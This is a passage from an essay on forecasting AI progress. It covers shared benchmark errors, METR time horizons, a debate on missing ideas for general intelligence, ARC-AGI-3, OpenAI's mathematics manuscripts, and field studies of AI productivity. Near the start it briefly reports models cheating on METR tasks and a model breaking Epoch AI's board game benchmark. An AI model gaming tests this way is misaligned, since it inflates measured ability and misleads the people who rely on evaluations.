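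No rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting them as successes can overstate the model's ability, but counting them all as failures can understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR (2026) had reported in January that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. Cheating that METR failed to detect would raise all three estimates. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

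METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Instead, it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. This was a reasonable way to assess the model's risks, but a result interpreted with the help of the trend can't also serve as an independent check on the trend.

### Whether combining tests cancels the errors

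Defenders of combined scores can accept that individual benchmarks have faults and argue that averaging many of them cancels the errors. This works for independent errors, but much less well for shared ones. If $n$ tests each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error in their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\right)$$

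If 20 tests each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are uncorrelated, the typical error in the average is 2.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is 5.8 points. Adding another 80 tests with the same correlation reduces it only to 5.5 points.

Some faults are probably close to independent, such as a wrong answer key for a geometry problem and a badly written software test. But the two SWE-bench versions had similar faults because both took tests from open-source projects, whose programmers had written them to check one particular change, not every possible solution. Replacing the old benchmark with the new one, or averaging the two, therefore only partly fixes the problem.

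Training on published test material can affect many benchmarks at once, since newer models have had more opportunity to learn from all of them. A tendency to cheat can carry over from one test to another. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Elliot Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark. Hill-climbing also affects every benchmark that developers care about.

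An error that is the same size for every model changes the level of a combined score but not its trend. Errors that grow over time are more serious for a forecaster. If exposure to test material added one more point to the ECI every year, one of the 14 points of annual growth would not represent better ability. Adding benchmarks with the same exposure wouldn't reveal this, but comparing public benchmarks with private ones might, as long as the private questions had stayed private and their answer keys were correct.

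Epoch AI has started a programme called Benchmark Reviews to publish consistent information on benchmark quality. Such audits help forecasters remove bad tests or give them less weight, but they can't show whether well-made tests all leave out the same important ability.

### An audit of the evidence behind forecasts

Costa (2026) set out to forecast when AI systems would reach capability milestones, but found that the public data did not support dated forecasts without strong extra assumptions. The preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions.

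One obstacle was that 43 models had estimates of training compute and 26 had METR time horizons, but only seven had both. All 35 models with freely downloadable weights had a compute estimate but no METR horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate. A forecaster who wanted to predict time horizons from compute would therefore have to rely on seven models and assume that they resembled the rest. This would be risky because whether a company discloses its compute depends on its policies and on when it released the model.

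The evidence was also concentrated, with 52 of the 71 quantitative results (mostly benchmark scores) coming from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. METR's results are useful, but they aren't 52 independent checks, because measurements made with the same tasks and scoring rules can share the same mistakes.

Changing a test can also change the trend. Costa compared the seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task suite. A model that was one doubling ahead of another on the old version was about 1.2 doublings ahead on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones without any change in the models. The true difference could be larger, because Costa's method treats the old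 scores as exact, which usually makes the estimate too low. Seven models are also too few to measure the difference well, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

These findings apply more to forecasts from time horizons than to those from the ECI. Costa chose the systems partly to study the relation between compute and capability, which helps explain METR's large share of the results. The ECI paper drew on more varied sources, though many of its benchmarks could still share errors from hill-climbing or leaked test questions.

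Costa thinks dated forecasts can still be defensible if forecasters report the exact test version, harness, computing budget and how they linked old scores to new ones. They should also say how much their sources depend on one another. Otherwise, readers may assume a narrow range of dates accounts for errors in the tests, when it reflects only how closely the past scores fit a line.

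## Whether a rising score can hide a missing idea

Even if benchmarks sampled tasks fairly, critics of forecasting from combined scores would still object that general intelligence may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Models could perform more tasks every year, and their scores could keep rising, without researchers getting any closer to those ideas. AI would then have a conceptual gap, meaning that it lacks an ability or idea and that its success on performable tasks might not reveal this. Performable tasks are those that someone can specify in advance, give to a model and score. Critics worry that counting them draws attention away from what is missing.

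Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes this case in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski. Demski expected general AI much sooner than Benson-Tilsen did, though he became less confident during the debate.

### The induction from old tasks to new ones

Benson-Tilsen thinks that most people who expect AGI soon are relying on an induction. They reason that because models keep succeeding at tasks that earlier models failed, they will soon succeed at tasks that require really new ideas, even though they may still do badly on those now. He asks what justifies this inference, since the successes so far might all be on tasks that don't require new ideas.

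He compares this to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles kept getting more powerful only because people invented other ways to move them.

The comparison partly supports the forecaster, because a chart of pulling power would have kept rising after people stopped using horses. Benson-Tilsen agrees that technologies often improve continuously because people find a new approach when the old one stops improving. A forecaster can therefore accept that current methods are insufficient and still expect the trend to continue, as it did when reasoning models arrived in 2024. But that forecast assumes that people will find the next idea in time, and the old trend gives little information about whether they will.

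His own argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. Computers don't implement those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas.
4. Nobody knows how much is missing, so a forecast should be spread over a long period.

In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen gives gradient descent and universal computation as examples of the kind of idea he means. He argues that such ideas come from a few people thinking deeply, often about one another's earlier insights, so hiring more researchers makes them arrive only a little sooner. He says he holds the view that ideas are missing "not super strongly", and doesn't claim to know it.

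Demski accepts the first step but expects the ideas to be easier to find. He points out that a pile of steel is much more likely to become a bridge if people are trying to build one. He disputes the third step by saying that he can talk to his computer much as he would to a person, which both of them might once have considered strong evidence.

### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen replies that when a language model does something impressive, people conclude only that the model is more intelligent than they expected. He argues that they should also conclude that the task required less intelligence than they thought, a step he calls the missing update.

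Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new system has general intelligence, and that 90% of systems with general intelligence could hold a fluent conversation, but only 5% of those without it could. If the system converses fluently, the chance that it has general intelligence rises to two-thirds. Now suppose you learn that half of the systems without general intelligence could converse fluently too. The chance falls to one in six, so the conversation is still evidence of general intelligence, but much weaker.

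Rising scores have hidden a missing idea before. A commenter on Thane Ruthenis's sceptical essay *A Bear Case* (2025) mentions chess, which Douglas Hofstadter wrongly expected to require general intelligence.

The second adjustment needs its own evidence, or a critic could use it to dismiss any success. Benson-Tilsen finds such evidence in how models fail. If a person explains category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) well, you can infer that they could recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar problem. He says this inference doesn't work for language models, because developers optimise them for short, scorable tasks with plenty of examples.

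Demski had seen models explain textbook category theory without mistakes but make basic errors when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. However, he had not tried the same conversation with a reasoning model, and he suspected better training might solve the problem. He also agreed with a version of the missing update, because he had expected fluent conversation to come with more understanding than it did.

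### Whether a benchmark could reveal the gap

Demski asked whether someone could turn Benson-Tilsen's claims about analogies into a benchmark. Benson-Tilsen replied that benchmarks are a poor way to test the important things. Their tasks are usually short and similar to one another, with an obvious criterion for success. Benchmarks are hard to make without these features, but the features make them worse tests of general intelligence.

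He contrasts AI research with evolution. Natural selection can favour a genetic change that improves how a brain develops over 20 years, just as it can favour one that helps within half a second. AI researchers get most of their feedback from brief, separate tasks, so he expects them to produce systems that are very good at such tasks and much worse at thinking that takes years.

Demski had already written that current methods might be able to reach whatever level people can test, including levels far above human ability. Benson-Tilsen asked whether Demski's failed conversation about category theory counted as a test. Demski said it did, and that people could make a benchmark out of it.

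He is probably right about failures that people can reproduce. First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians set for AI systems, partly tests originality. Scientific American reports that the organisers looked for problems that needed some originality rather than a mix of standard techniques, and that in a later round they brought paid experts together at Harvard for two days to grade the answers. Testing original work is therefore possible, though expensive. But the organisers still chose the problems, so a model could do well without having to find a question worth asking or a concept worth inventing.

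### Demski's replies

#### Fixing weaknesses one at a time

Demski argues that researchers can overcome the weaknesses of current models without a theory of intelligence, by finding and fixing one weakness after another. He compares this to a game of whack-a-mole with unlimited attempts. AI developers had already made two large changes to their training methods. They trained ChatGPT on human judgements of its answers in 2022, and trained reasoning models on problems with checkable answers in 2024.

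Mateusz Bagiński, who had suggested the whack-a-mole comparison, replied that fixing individual weaknesses might not remove whatever keeps producing them. He accepted that such fixes might eventually succeed given unlimited attempts, but the debate was about whether they would succeed within a few years.

Suppose researchers fix one important weakness every three months. If eight remain, they will finish in two years, but if forty remain, they will need ten. The combined score could rise in the same way for the first two years in both cases, because it reflects the weaknesses already fixed and not how many are left.

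#### Calling whatever is unsolved fundamental

Demski also worries about a "god of the gaps" argument, named after the practice of attributing to God whatever science has not yet explained. People can define "creativity" in many ways, and they can easily keep redefining it as whatever AI can't do yet.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write code for the function. Demski considered this a small example of forming a concept from data. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a new name to something it already knew. He contrasted it with a child who works out for herself what a chair is and learns the word afterwards. They had no agreed way to distinguish these two kinds of learning, so each could fit the result into his own view.

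#### Creativity in degrees

Demski thinks models are already slightly creative and will become more so as they grow and training improves. He assumed Benson-Tilsen put models' ability to deal with new problems at zero, but Benson-Tilsen corrected him and called it "tiny but nonzero". They agree that models have a little of this ability but disagree about whether it is growing.

One ability can stay weak while others improve. A combined score wouldn't show this, just as coding and mathematics scores can't show whether models are getting better at learning on the job.

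The best evidence would be a series of models tested on the same kind of unfamiliar problem. Demski cites a related result from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some entrants roughly matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen objected that this was far below current models. Demski replied that he had once thought even GPT-2's level was impossible with so little data, and that the entrants had small budgets. The result is evidence against a fundamental limit on learning from little data, but it doesn't show that models are learning to form new concepts.

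#### Progress without creativity

Demski's last reply is that AI may not need to be creative to help people build general AI. If it could search all existing ideas about intelligence, combine them and write working code, researchers could try many more ideas. A professor's plan that now takes several generations of students 30 years might take a few weeks.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would speed up research somewhat, but doubts it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He thinks most people never have the kind of idea that is needed, however much spare time they have. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AI can speed up all research equally.

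### Whether research has a single speed

Steven Byrnes raised this question in the December 2024 discussion of Lifland's benchmarks-plus-gaps method. The method allows less time for closing the gaps if AI speeds up research, and Byrnes objected to treating all AI research as if it moved at one speed. Technology has made clocks far cheaper to produce but has hardly changed how long a haircut takes. Likewise, AI might become very good at implementing and debugging plans without helping much with the ideas behind a new approach.

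The size of the effect depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If a share $s$ of research time goes on work that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest $k$ times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

If half of research time is spent on ideas and the rest of the work becomes ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.8. If ideas take 10% of the time, the factor is about 5.3. Lifland's endpoint was a fivefold increase in the speed of algorithmic progress. AI can't achieve that if more than a fifth of the time goes on work it can't speed up, even if it does everything else instantly. The formula leaves out Demski's point that quick experiments may also help people have better ideas.

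Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, agreed that one speed was a simplification and that some research would speed up more than other research. He asked whether Byrnes meant that the research needed for AGI was of the slow kind. Byrnes said he was raising that as a possibility. Lifland then gave two conditions that would together make his method uninformative:

- AI that substantially speeds up AI research will require a change of approach as large as the one that led to language models.
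- Benchmark trends don't help to predict such changes.

Lifland doubted that a new approach was necessary, and thought fast coding would probably help find one if it was. Progress accelerated in April 2024, and the acceleration could not be seen in earlier scores, which is some evidence that benchmarks can't predict new approaches. If they can't, a forecast can be too late as well as too early, because progress after the change was faster than the trend implied.

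#### Belief propagation as a test case

Byrnes's example of an idea that computers couldn't have brought forward was belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities when many unknowns depend on one another. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no unknowns in a chain, each depending directly only on the one before it, and you want the probability that the last is "yes". Checking every combination means going through more than a billion cases. Belief propagation instead passes a short summary along the chain:

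$$m_{i+1}(x_{i+1}) = \sum_{x_i} P(x_{i+1} \mid x_i)\, m_i(x_i)$$

Here $m_i(x_i)$ is the probability that unknown $i$ has the value $x_i$. Each of the 29 links takes four multiplications, so the whole calculation takes 116.

Byrnes credited Judea Pearl with developing the method in 1982. He argued that a person could do it on an abacus and that social scientists had been collecting suitable data since the 1800s. He therefore doubted that more computing power and automated assistants would have produced it sooner.

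The statistician Radford Neal replied that Robert Gallager had published the method in 1962. Gallager used it to decode error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair mistakes in a message. Neal had recognised in 1996 that Gallager's method was the same as Pearl's.

Another commenter explained what Gallager and Pearl had each missed. Gallager accepted approximate answers but didn't notice that his method worked on other probability problems. Pearl saw that the method was general, but he wanted exact answers, so he limited it to networks without loops. The most useful version was general and accepted approximate answers. The commenter suggested that an AI in the 1960s that could read every paper could have pointed someone with a probability problem to Gallager's work.

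This correction weakens Byrnes's example considerably, because much of the delay came from nobody connecting two fields, and AI systems have since shown that they can help with that. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 found published solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs a website of Erdős problems hadn't known about these solutions, so finding them was useful. OpenAI employees had wrongly announced in October 2025 that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems.

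Byrnes can still point out that someone had to invent the method, and that Gallager didn't see how general it was. Finding a published answer to a known question is easier than noticing that a decoding method solves a whole class of other problems. We also can't tell from one historical case how often each kind of delay occurs. Byrnes accepted that there was no clear line between science and engineering in AI, but still thought research ranged from insight to routine work, and that AI might be much less useful for insight.

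### ARC-AGI-3

Since the debate in mid-2025, ARC-AGI-3 has provided something closer to the test Demski suggested. It consists of two-dimensional puzzle games that are new to the player, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, it tests whether AI agents can adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published these scores in 2026:

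| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

In March a critic could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that models lacked some basic ability to learn, but six months later that claim would have been hard to defend.

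The two scores for Astra come from the same model on the same day. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, more than the 33-point difference between Opus 5 in July and Astra on the Standard harness. OpenAI emphasised the 99.9% result in its announcement, according to EconoTimes (2026), but the Standard result is better for comparing companies' models.

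OpenAI had already found that memory made a large difference. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and turning on compaction, which shortens old material to make room for more. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

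This supports Demski's view that a weakness that looks fundamental can turn out to have an engineering solution. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to keep working out the same rules, so a low score can reflect forgetting more than an inability to learn. But the harness doesn't explain the whole rise, since Astra also did far better than earlier models on the Standard version.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are short compared with research, have clear goals and share a format, so success on them is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's prediction that AI will do well on tasks with those features. Success is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models can't adapt to anything new than against the claim that they can't produce the ideas behind general intelligence.

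### Mathematics in 2026

#### FrontierMath Tier 4

The hardest tier of FrontierMath went from nearly unsolved to saturated in little more than a year. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra had since reached 97.6% on the corrected version. Astra then solved the last problem that remained unsolved by any AI.

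Strong results on FrontierMath do little to decide between the two sides, because some sceptics expected them too. In *A Bear Case*, written before Tier 4 existed, Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat the benchmark by the end of 2025, but he didn't expect current methods to lead to AGI. FrontierMath also supplies the problems and the definitions, so a model doesn't have to find a question that other mathematicians will want to pursue.

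#### The unit distance problem

Open research problems are a better test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for a fixed $\delta > 0$. Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ could be 0.014.

OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, and nine of them published a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). One of the nine, Tim Gowers, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". The proof is stronger evidence of original work than a benchmark score, because experts checked it and no published solution existed for the model to find.

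#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science.

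If each family solves one of the problems, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. OpenAI released only the results it considered significant, so this figure isn't the model's success rate.

In October, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the rest, readers had to rely on ordinary written proofs. A Lean proof gives good reason to trust the logic, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem, but it doesn't show that the result is new or important.

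OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a single sign error undid the argument in one and affected the other two, according to a Retraction Watch report summarised in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but one day is far too short to find most of the errors in hundreds of papers.

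Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's mathematical advisory group confirmed the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia says that the group did not endorse them. The second account is more plausible, because the group advised on how to release the results, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* also describes the results as not independently verified.

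#### Where the ideas came from

Even when a proof is correct, it can be unclear how much the model contributed. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts, so readers can't tell whether they only stated the problem or also suggested the main idea. According to Engadget, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model and repeat the results.

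OpenAI's claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, has already led to a dispute of this kind. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the accusation were true, the proof could still be correct, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI can supply a missing idea.

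It also matters whether other mathematicians can use the proofs. Information Age describes an experienced mathematician who found one of the papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. A poorly written proof can still be correct, but other people need to be able to find any useful new concept it contains.

The manuscripts are stronger evidence for Demski's side than the benchmarks are. If just the formally verified results are new, models can do a large amount of research that people had not done. That would also count against the idea that training on human writing limits models to what people already know. But it would not show that models can choose the concepts and questions that lead to a new field, which is the ability Benson-Tilsen had in mind.

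### What would count against each side

Benson-Tilsen had said what would surprise him before OpenAI published the manuscripts. He predicted that, over the next few years, language models probably wouldn't:

- invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those that people invent
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time using 300 times less training data (he later thought that 1,000 or 3,000 times might be a better threshold)

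He told a commenter who asked about AI solutions to two Erdős problems that they had changed his mind very little. An AI can prove something new without inventing a concept that others want to use. He would be surprised if mathematicians began taking many concepts from models' reasoning and building theory on them.

This is a fair answer to Demski's worry about shifting criteria, because Benson-Tilsen set his criterion in advance. He then weakened the answer by adding that even useful new concepts might not be much of a step towards general intelligence. If he made that argument after models had met his criterion, it would be hard to see what could count against his view.

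Other sceptics chose results that are easier to check. Cole Wyeth, a commenter on the debate, said he would change his mind if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, within that range, although METR's tasks are tidier than most software work. Ruthenis wrote in *A Bear Case* that AI "solving" mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions. The 722 manuscripts don't solve mathematics, but they come closer than he expected current methods to get.

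Demski also set tests for his view. He said that if language models were still worse than children at unfamiliar games at the end of 2025, he would expect general AI considerably later. ARC-AGI-3 wasn't designed to compare models with children, but the scores near zero in March 2026 suggest that models would have failed such a test at the deadline. Later scores suggest a delay of months. He also said that if nothing extraordinary had happened by about 2030, when he expected growth in computing power to slow, it would be evidence against the current approach.

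The two sides could learn more from the manuscripts by listing the new concepts in them, then counting how many appear in other mathematicians' work over the next few years. They would need to do the same for a sample of human papers on similar problems, since most human papers don't introduce a concept that anyone else adopts. This count would test Benson-Tilsen's prediction directly, but it would be of little use as an early warning. Mathematicians can take years to adopt a new concept, and several more generations of models may have come out by then.

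## How scores compare with real work

Researchers can check how much useful work today's models do, and whether models with higher scores do more of it, without settling what AI lacks. This tests, at one point in time, whether the combined score tracks what the forecast is about (premise 4). But an ECI of 169 doesn't correspond to anything in a workplace, so the comparison needs a conversion. The usual rule of thumb is that a rise of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon.

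### From ECI points to hours

If a model with an ECI of $C_1$ has an 80% horizon of $h_1$, the rule gives a model with an ECI of $C_2$ a horizon of

$$h_2 = h_1 \cdot 2^{(C_2 - C_1)/5}$$

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so Claude Fable 5.2 should manage tasks twice as long. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the length of tasks that models can manage should double about every 4.3 months.

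The five-point rule comes from models that have both an ECI and a time horizon measured by METR. It is close to the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted to an earlier set of models. Ten points make the horizon four times as long under the rule and nearly five times as long under their conversion. Both conversions relate one kind of test result to another, without using observations of people working with AI, so the rule could predict METR's measurements well and still be a poor guide to what a model does in an office.

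METR's measurements are also least certain for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Estimates of the 80% horizon should be more reliable, because that horizon is shorter and METR has more tasks of that length.

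### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares ECI-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own researchers. The last column of this table follows from his other numbers:

| Company | Task length at 80% success | ECI-based estimate is longer by | ECI-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 times | about 6 hours |
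| OpenAI | 16 minutes, after adjustment | 33 times | about 9 hours |

Naam concludes that time-horizon charts may be accurate for benchmarks but badly overstate what AI can do in real AI research. He finds a gap of more than a hundredfold for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He also argues that the gaps are growing.

Part of the difference comes from the conversion. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so his six and nine hours are extrapolations. Four hours is 27 times Google's figure and 15 times OpenAI's. Those ratios are too low for the models of late 2026, but they don't depend on the five-point rule.

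Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is about four times the estimate behind Naam's ratio for OpenAI. If both estimates refer to the same success rate, the difference is equivalent to ten ECI points.

### How the companies measured their own work

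OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, covers January to July. Its data come from researchers' everyday use of coding agents, AI systems that can write and run code over many steps. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

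In that report, success didn't always mean that the agent had worked alone. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. The follow-up of 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives estimated rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
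| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and evaluate models (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

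According to Naam, Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but finds that AI is automating some components while people remain involved.

### Why the task lengths may not match

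METR and the companies time tasks differently. METR's times come mostly from skilled people who usually don't know the code in advance, while OpenAI estimates its times. If those estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's systems, they will be much shorter for the same work. Naam accepts that the gap could be as large as the tenfold difference between METR's own engineers and outsiders. A full tenfold correction would reduce his ratios to about three for OpenAI and four for Google. But it is unclear whether OpenAI's estimates are for someone that familiar with the systems, and if they aren't, the correction should be smaller.

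Requests at work can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break. Naam raised OpenAI's 80% task length to allow for this, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

But the 80% length is very sensitive to such corrections. OpenAI's two October success rates can be plotted at the geometric midpoint of each task group, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two points, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam's figure is also 16 minutes, but only by coincidence, because his includes the upward adjustment. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, the success rates on the others would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% length would rise to 26 minutes.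 Two points can't determine a curve well, and 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks in either group. Still, the calculation shows how agents that complete nearly half of three-hour tasks can have an 80% length of about a quarter of an hour.

The curve falls slowly with length because success depends so much on the kind of work. Suppose agents succeed at 95% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, regardless of length, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The average success rate is then 60% at every length. There is no length at which it reaches 80%, even though researchers could rely on agents for half of the work. A single task length for a whole company doesn't show this difference, just as a combined score can fail to show a weak skill.

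METR has found gaps of a similar size between different sets of test tasks. Time horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Differences between kinds of tasks could therefore produce a 33-fold or 41-fold gap, even without any special contrast between tests and real work.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warned in November that changes in those choices may account for part of the improvement, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. If researchers learn which requests agents handle well, success rates could rise even if the models don't improve. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. If tasks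 within each group also became harder, success rates would understate the models' improvement.

Agents can be useful even when their 80% length is short. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI survey preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. These are hypothetical choices by people who build the product, but they make sense if failed attempts are quick to check. A user can run several agents, keep the good results and discard the rest, so agents with a success rate well below 80% may still save a lot of time.

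### Trials and field studies

#### Software developers

Company records can't show what would have happened without AI. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether each task allowed AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

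The developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. A time horizon measures whether a model can finish a task alone, while the trial measured whether it helped an expert who already knew the code. Someone who relied on the time horizon might therefore have mistakenly expected the model to save time.

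METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these results unreliable because some developers refused to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Both behaviors probably made AI look less helpful than it was. The direction of the change from the first trial is consistent with rising scores, but its size is too uncertain to check a conversion from ECI points.

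*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. Output rose sharply at first in the projects that adopted Cursor, but the increase was temporary, while their code remained more complex and produced more automatic warnings.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between activity and results, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as fast, AI would have to have left about 64% of the work behind a release no faster than before. Developers may also have written code that was never going to lead to a release. In either case, models can become better at coding, and people can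 use them to write much more code, without a similar increase in what users receive.

#### Whole projects

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents larger assignments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents worked on questions from two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

The agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs. They also struggled to abandon dead ends, manage their resources and follow instructions. A check with a second model and a different harness reproduced these failures. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that doing the engineering parts of research well doesn't guarantee success at the whole project.

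Epoch AI's researchers tried something similar with their own jobs. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, each model got about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. No model could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results.

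This test gives some support to premise 4 as a claim about order. GPT-6 Astra, which shared the highest ECI at the time, roughly tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1, whose ECI was three points lower. Models with freely downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks. By the five-point rule, Astra's horizon should have been about one and a half times as long as Fable 5.1's, but 11 tasks are too few to detect a difference of that size.

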